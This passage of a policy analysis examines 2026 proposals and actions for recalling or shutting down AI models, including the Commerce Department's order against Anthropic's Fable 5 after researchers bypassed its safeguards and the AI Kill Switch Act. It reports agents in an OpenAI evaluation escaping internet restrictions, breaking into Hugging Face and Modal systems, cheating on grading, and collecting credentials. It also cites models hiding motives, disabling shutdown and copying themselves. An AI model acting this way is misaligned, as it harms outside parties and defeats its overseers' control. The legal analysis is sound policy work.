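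The European Commission regards recall as a last resort, and its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice". Staffing also limits its use of recall. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small, and cited a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030.

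On August 24 the EU's AI Office made its first formal demands for information from companies that supply general-purpose models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems that summer, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reached.

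In November the Commission was still collecting facts, asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That month Russell joined an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up with every available measure, up to removal from the market. No recall under Article 93 had been reported by early December.

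### The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026

The US government had no recall law when it came closest to recalling an AI model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Government officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

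On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a suit over the order, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Dawn reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The order did not apply to American citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models online.

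Lutnick relied on two legal powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let the department tell a company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including close allies, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

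It is also doubtful that these powers cover a chatbot. A user abroad who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology. The department itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. The department's best counterargument is that a rival can extract some of a model's abilities by training its own model on huge numbers of that model's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay's response is that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

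The evidence was also disputed. According to Mayer Brown, public reports described a method that unlocked the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code. Anthropic reported that the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an attack. In the company's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. If the company's tests were right, the order removed very little capability, since the other models stayed available.

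On June 18 four House members, including Obernolte and Lieu, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and whether it had judged all models by the same standard. They also asked what would bring the models back and who would decide. Most of these questions would already have had answers under a recall statute.

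Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Its complaint described Fable 5 as "integral" to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company argued that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days when it went offline, so Legion had either come to depend on it very quickly or overstated its dependence. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch".

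The government lifted the order in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, which let some US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

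Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon researchers' technique. The company reported that this worked in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new safeguards also block more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to go offline while the company improved them.

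Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter gave no criteria for restoring them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided in that case whether the order was lawful.

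The episode showed that a government can get a hosted model taken offline worldwide within hours, and that a developer under that pressure can produce a fix in under three weeks. But the order was prompted by a weakness that people could exploit, and nobody alleged that Fable 5 had copied itself or broken into anything on its own. The order came ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models. Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

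### Whether any bill in Congress creates a recall duty

As of early December 2026, no known bill introduced in Congress contains a full recall duty for AI models, meaning one that defines the violation, requires notice to users and sets conditions for a model's return to the market.

The proposals closest to a forced recall are emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would provide two of the steps missing in June, a legal standard and a way to return a model to service. But a narrow jailbreak would not normally meet the bill's standard of catastrophic risk, and developers would have no duty to withdraw a model on their own initiative. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns after certain incidents.

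Another pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, could make an order like Lutnick's in June easier to defend in court. It would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to technology already under export controls, which would remove one of the main objections to his order. The department would still have to show that the model itself falls under those controls. Because the bill is about foreign access, it would give the government no authority over a dangerous model that a company offered only to Americans.

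## The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the government order a dangerous AI model shut down. The bill is closer than any other before Congress to the kill switch Russell asked for in 2023. It might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which made the bill famous.

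### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In each task, a model has to exploit a flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck, mostly on those 198, began looking for answers outside the test without any human directing them to, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

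Over several days starting July 11, the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. An internal research model was responsible for most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

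The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the right answers from cheating in other ways, but they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found the answers. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized and then carried on, while others refused to take part.

The agents also took control of part of a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services, and that models had accessed a few more accounts during other evaluations. Anthropic and Meta acknowledged similar incidents that summer. On August 6, Lieu told CNBC that closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’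 bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the intrusion the next day. A regulator that heard only from the victim would have known about the attack for several days without knowing which company to send an order to.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model's weights and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

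Lieu and Moran cited the break-in when they introduced their bill, but they did not write it in response to the break-in. Virtualization Review (2026) pointed out that the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement and eight days before OpenAI's.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that sum buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, a little over half the threshold in S. 2938. As computing gets cheaper, developers will be able to train larger models without reaching $100 million.

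A company must also operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the technology to third parties through a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must have taken in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The revenue condition could exclude the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had no revenue in 2025. If "such technology" means a single model, the bill could not have applied to Fable 5 before 2027. A court might avoid this result by treating a company's whole line of models as one technology. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could also change this result, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after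 that.

The bill probably doesn't cover a developer that only publishes model weights for download, since it runs no hosted service. It probably doesn't cover small models either. Qwen3.6-27B, which replicated itself in Palisade's tests, would have cost about $11 million to train at the same chip price, assuming 40 trillion tokens of training data.

### What companies would have to do

DHS, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to write rules for companies. The rules would require each company to maintain the ability to stop running the model, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

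When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, so a hospital or power company that relied on a model might get a replacement instead of losing service at once.

The bill does not require anyone to test the switch. DHS would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, due 90 days after the deadline for the rules. A company could satisfy the bill's wording with an untested switch that stops the model only on the company's own servers. The switch Russell proposed would also address copies elsewhere.

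Companies would have to report a "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it, a longer deadline than the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act or the seven days in Moran's own reporting bill. The reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. But unlike Moran's reporting bill, this bill would not protect companies that report from enforcement, so a report could lead directly to a shutdown order.

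### The four kinds of covered incident

A covered incident is any of the following, if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
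- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill gives four examples of loss of control: a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing its safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gaining unauthorized access to its own model weights.

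Loss of control is by far the broadest category. It has no minimum level of harm, and its examples do not limit it because the word "including" introduces them. If a programmer asks an agent to fix some software and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken version passes, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and the agent's developer would have 15 days to tell DHS. OpenAI says leading models still cheat in ways like this, so a cautious company might send the department many trivial reports.

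It is also unclear whether misuse counts as a loss of control. The bill does not define "operator", but elsewhere it mentions operators and users separately. If users are not operators, a user who tricks a model into attacking a website causes an attack that neither the developer nor the operator intended. DHS could then treat a successful jailbreak as a loss of control, although most people would say that the user had control of the model.

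### The emergency order

The homeland security secretary could order a company to act after determining that a covered incident *has occurred* and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the bill as letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That phrase fits the graduated measures that DHS must consider when it writes the rules, but not the secretary's emergency power, which requires an actual incident, though not necessarily a catastrophic one.

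The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could require the company to use any of the four shutdown abilities. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users and operators where practical how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. DHS would then verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the company's premises, and the secretary would report to Congress on the incident and the order.

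A company would have 48 hours after receiving an order to ask for reconsideration. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force while the company waited. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

This procedure is fuller than the one Anthropic had under the Commerce Department's order in June. Lieu argued in an opinion article that the episode proved the need for his bill, because "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." However, the bill might not have allowed an order in that case, because researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 by trying to get around its safeguards, which could count as structured testing.

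The bill would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, in both cases after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that only just met the revenue condition would take in about $1.4 million a day from the technology, less than even the lower maximum. The bill excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

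### How it compares with Russell's proposal

The bill adopts much of Russell's termination obligation but none of his behavioral ban. A covered incident is not itself a violation, so a company whose model broke into a thousand computers would owe nothing under the bill if it had maintained a switch, reported on time and obeyed any order.

Unlike Russell's proposal, the bill does not require a company to use its switch until DHS orders it to, and the secretary "may" give the order but need not. With this discretion, the secretary can avoid withdrawing a popular model over one trivial violation. But a secretary who feared the economic cost, or was friendly with the company, could also leave a dangerous model running.

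The bill doesn't mention self-replication or break-ins. The closest it comes to self-replication is a system's unauthorized access to its own weights. This is a good threshold because access comes before copying, while there is still only one system to stop. But that threshold would not cover an agent that installs a different model, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's tests.

DHS could still argue that an unprompted copy or break-in was a loss of control because the system was pursuing an unintended goal. The department would then have to show what the developer had intended and what the system was trying to do. Under Russell's list, an unauthorized copy would be a violation regardless of the system's goal.

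The bill also sets no conditions for a model's return. The secretary could lift an order the next day or leave it in place for years, and the company would have no duty to find or fix the cause. The FRONTIER Act requires an order to state what would end it, which is more practical than setting no conditions or demanding proof, as Russell does, that the behavior would never recur.

### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in

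The break-in caused no reported deaths, and neither company gave a figure for the damage in its account. Concealment is also doubtful, because OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning during the test. DHS would most likely have to rely on loss of control.

OpenAI's two accounts support different conclusions about whether the agents had an unintended goal. In July the company described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", which was the goal it had given them. By that description, only the means were unintended. In August it reported that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is much closer to the bill's definition. The agents also got around restrictions on their internet access, which resembles one of the bill's examples.

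The testing exception is a larger obstacle. OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking a test throughout, with safeguards the company had lowered for that purpose. The bill exempts red-teaming and "other structured testing", but it requires "a controlled environment" only for red-teaming. An evaluation could therefore still count as structured testing after the agents had left the environment built for it.

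DHS could reply that the break-in happened outside the test, on the servers of a company that never agreed to take part. Lawmakers exempt tests so that developers can provoke dangerous behavior where it won't hurt anyone, and that reason no longer applies once an agent reaches an outsider's computer. The sponsors evidently read their bill this way. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names the Hugging Face break-in and says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" it. But courts give press releases little weight, and the drafters chose the exception's wording before they could have known about the incident.

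The DHS reading makes better policy, but OpenAI's fits the bill's text at least as well, and a company threatened with a shutdown would have good reason to take the question to court. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence that ends the exception as soon as a system acts on a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. Moran's reporting bill, with its narrower testing exception, comes closer to this.

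As written, the exception for testing applies when a model's safeguards are likely to be weakest. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The same model can therefore be far more dangerous in an exempt test than in the regulated product.

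### Models that a company keeps for itself

OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats covered systems as those a company offers to third parties, which would exclude the model. Several parts of the bill support that reading. Its revenue condition implies a product on sale, it requires the ability to cut off users, and the section's heading refers to "deployment-corrections".

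The text also allows a broader reading. The conditions about customers and revenue define which companies the bill covers, while the definition of covered technology mentions only the cost of computing. A covered company must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could mean any sufficiently expensive model it runs. OpenAI would be covered because of the models it sells, and on this reading the bill would also apply to its research models that meet the cost threshold. OpenAI has described the research model behind the break-in as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it has not published its computing cost.

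The choice between these readings could have affected whether anyone outside OpenAI was warned. In late May, while OpenAI was training research models, a team there noticed that an agent had internet access it was not supposed to have. Training does not clearly count as structured testing. Had the bill been in force, OpenAI would have had nothing to report under the narrower reading, but if the bill covered internal models, the company might have had to report a loss of control by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in.

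| Episode in 2026 | Did it happen in structured testing? | Was the model on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain forbidden internet access in late May | Probably not, because the models were in training | No |
| Research model's agents break into Hugging Face in July | Disputed | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol agents copy private Hugging Face data to a public dataset in July | Disputed | Yes, but with stronger safeguards |

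None of the three episodes clearly falls within the bill. DHS could apply the bill to the first episode only under the broader reading of covered technology, and to the third only under a favorable reading of the testing exception. It would need both readings to apply the bill to the second.

Even if an order had been possible, it would have come late, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model by July 28. DHS could still have checked that the model was off and made sure the company kept the evidence. DHS could also have ordered GPT-5.6 Sol off the market, but that would have been hard to justify as proportionate, because the released version had safeguards the test version lacked.

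### Supporters and critics

Several AI safety and policy groups endorsed the bill. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued in the sponsors' press release that brakes allow cars to go fast, and that companies able to stop their agents would win more customers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, called the bill "a great step in the right direction" but said more was needed to address the risk of human extinction. The release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down.

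Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, an article for the conservative website Townhall, objected that the bill would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". This is an exaggeration, because the secretary must first find that an incident has occurred, act in proportion to it, report to Congress and, if the company sues, defend the decision in court. But Charles is right that the bill gives the secretary a lot of power. Since an unintended goal is enough to count as a loss of control, a secretary who wanted a pretext could probably find one at any large developer.

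Semafor raised the practical difficulty that a capable model may try to prevent people from switching it off. Researchers have already caught models hiding their motives, disabling the switch and copying themselves elsewhere. The bill would treat hiding motives or disabling the switch as a covered incident if it happened outside a test. An order to the developer may not stop a copy already running on outside servers.

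### A separate Senate bill and the prospects for passage

The House bill, H.R. 9917, has no known companion in the Senate. A separate proposal from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. The developer would decide when to use the switch, so the government would not gain the emergency power central to the House bill.

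On September 16 Kennedy tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay. In Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he said there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act on AI.

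Paul's objection applies less to the House bill, because its cost and revenue conditions would exclude nearly all medical software. The bill could still cover a very large software company that built its products on another developer's model, since it includes companies that operate a system incorporating the technology. Such a company could switch off its own product but not the underlying model.

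As of late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress. On November 18, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. If the bill lapses on January 3, he could reintroduce it as a member of the leadership that sets the new majority's agenda. He is already drafting a broader bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

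## Bills that ban superintelligence or let the government block a release

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government step in only after an incident. Two other kinds of proposal from 2026 would let it step in earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want a capability ban, which would outlaw AI systems based on what they can do. A group of senators and the company Anthropic have separately drafted bills that would let the government block a release.

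### How the Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence

Sanders, an independent, and Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The Senate bill is S. 5493. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

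The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, covered any system that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The introduced bill covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

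On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. If he was right, the word "match" in the September 3 wording would have made Astra a superintelligence. Under the introduced wording, Astra would also have to be better than people to qualify.

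It is still unclear which people a system would have to outdo. A chatbot that translates forty languages and drafts passable contracts already does better than the average adult at many written tasks, though perhaps worse than the best specialist in each. Sanders described superintelligence on X as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control." That test is much narrower than either version of the definition, because a system would have to outdo the best people and also be able to operate beyond human control.

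The other half of the definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or, in the introduced bill, its destruction. No safe experiment could directly show that a system has this ability. A regulator would have to infer it from narrower skills, such as hacking and persuasion, and experts would disagree about how much skill in each is enough to meet the definition.

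Russell gave up on a law of this kind in 2023 because nobody knew how to define such systems or identify their forerunners. The Sanders–Casar bill includes a definition and a list of warning signs meant to identify the forerunners.

### The precursor traits

According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and calls each a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. Deployment includes a company's internal use, so the ban could apply to a model its developer never meant to release, like the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

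Reason names two of the traits, the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

Hacking is one of the two acts Russell most wanted to forbid, and this is apparently the only bill in Congress that would take AI systems off the market because of it. But the bill bans systems for being able to hack. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to organizations that use it to defend their own networks, and the ban would probably cover that model even if it never accessed a computer without permission. Russell's rule would let the model stay in use because the computers' owners have agreed to it.

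The five traits in the press accounts include neither self-replication nor subverting a shutdown, so either could be the sixth. Even if self-replication isn't the sixth, the ban on hacking would cover many of the systems that can spread to other people's computers. Palisade's agents, for example, had to break into a server before they could install a copy there.

On September 3, the sponsors gave two different accounts of how the bill would treat AI systems that can resist being shut down. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill would ban. Under the summary, a new federal agency would instead supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks.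 By September 23, the list of banned traits included hacking.

Supervised removal concerns what a system can do, so it is not a ban on behavior. A developer whose model broke into a hundred computers would not have violated anything by that fact alone. Supervised removal is closer to the repair stage of a recall. The summary includes no requirement that the developer take the model offline in the meantime.

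It would be much stronger, however, when combined with the ban on precursor traits. A developer could not lawfully deploy a model that can hack, so the developer would have to withdraw the model from the market until it had removed that ability. This would in effect be a recall based on test results, even if no incident had occurred.

Removing the ability might also be impossible without ruining the product, because a model that can find and fix a flaw in a program has most of what it needs to exploit the flaw. Developers usually train a model to refuse requests to exploit flaws, or add a filter. Both leave the skill in place, and such measures can fail, as they did when the Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards.

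### The pause, the charters and the penalties

The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. Renting enough chips to reach it would cost roughly $17 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose a systemic risk.

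Qwen3.6-27B, the small model from Palisade's tests, would probably fall below even this threshold. The ban on precursor traits could still apply to it because it can break into servers.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the pause could therefore shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules, while a Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders could prolong it for years.

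Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. This resembles the licensing that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in September 2023. It also puts the burden of proof on companies, as Russell wanted, because they could not release a system without satisfying the department.

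Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The September 3 summary compares this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also proposes a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

Reason objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A recklessness standard would close the gap the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act leaves for companies that keep running an agent after several break-ins. But the bill also forbids possession. A student who downloaded Qwen3.6-27B after reading about Palisade's results would have knowingly taken the risk of owning an illegal system. Safety researchers would need an exception too, since they cannot study a dangerous model without possessing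 one.

### Whether the ban would cover today's AI

The sponsors' own description of current AI supports the main objection to their bill. Their September 23 press release said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill bans both abilities. Reason magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already use.

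The phrase "greatly accelerate" leaves room for argument about how much AI may speed up research. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with the research. A court might or might not call that a great acceleration. But as Reason points out, "automate" has no such qualifier, and automating any substantial part of the process might be enough.

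Two other traits look even broader. Any chatbot that can write a convincing lie or bluff in a card game has the capacity to deceive humans. An agent that edits its own saved instructions or installs a new tool has arguably modified its own functions. Without a minimum level of ability, they would cover most general-purpose assistants on sale, including many that nobody considers dangerous.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the "medical breakthroughs" the technology could bring. The ban would not cover a program that only reads X-rays. But a laboratory that uses a general-purpose model to search the literature and write its analysis code would lose that model, because the same model can hack and deceive.

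The sponsors could reply that the breadth is deliberate because they mean to stop the strongest current models. That defense works better for the pause, which is temporary and leaves existing products alone if it covers only new development, than for a permanent ban on possessing any system that can deceive someone. Congress could narrow the traits by setting a threshold for each, such as the ability to break into a defended network without human help. The developer and the government would then have to agree on a test, and the threshold would need revising as tests and models changed.

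### The case for stopping before anyone can test for control

Sanders told reporters that if AI companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control of the technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. In a September 3 release, his office noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development under certain conditions. It said that none of them had taken "meaningful steps" to do so, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to their promises. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after the summer's break-ins.

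The same break-ins are the sponsors' best evidence that the law needs to intervene before release, because OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders during an internal test. A more capable system might also recognize a test and behave well until it was over. If so, a developer could train a system it cannot control and find out only when the system acts, so the only safe time to stop would be before training. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

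This argument supports the pause better than it supports the rest of the bill. A developer knows how much computing it plans to use before training begins, and an inspector can check the figure against chips and electricity. The capability ban relies on testing, which the sponsors have reason to distrust because a model that hides its abilities would pass. Nobody can be sure whether a model has a precursor trait until it exists and somebody tests it, and by then the developer has already built the forbidden system.

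A pause in one country also leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. The bill could make it illegal for Americans to use a larger model from Alibaba, for example, but it could not stop Alibaba from training one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward agreements banning superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

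Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### The Senate negotiators' draft

Three senators with far more influence over the Senate's agenda were working on a different bill that September. They were John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) summarizes the bill's terms, which Reuters had reported from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

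The bill would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models, and they had published no text by September 14.

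A duty of care is a general standard, whereas Russell asked for specific rules. This standard would not ban models from copying themselves. A court would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions, and a developer that had taken the same precautions as its competitors might win even after a serious incident. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, so the bill might not cover an agent that broke into a company's server to finish an assignment.

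The blocking power could be much stronger than the duty. If the government can issue an order and leave the company to sue, the model normally stays off the market during the case unless a judge suspends the order. A new model may be out of date within months, so a long case could cost the company most of the model's value even if it won. The delay would also give officials time to examine a model they had good reason to fear.

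Klobuchar insisted that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Whether the government ever uses its power to block a release will depend largely on who runs the tests, because it would struggle to defend an order in court without evidence from testing the model.

### Anthropic's draft bill

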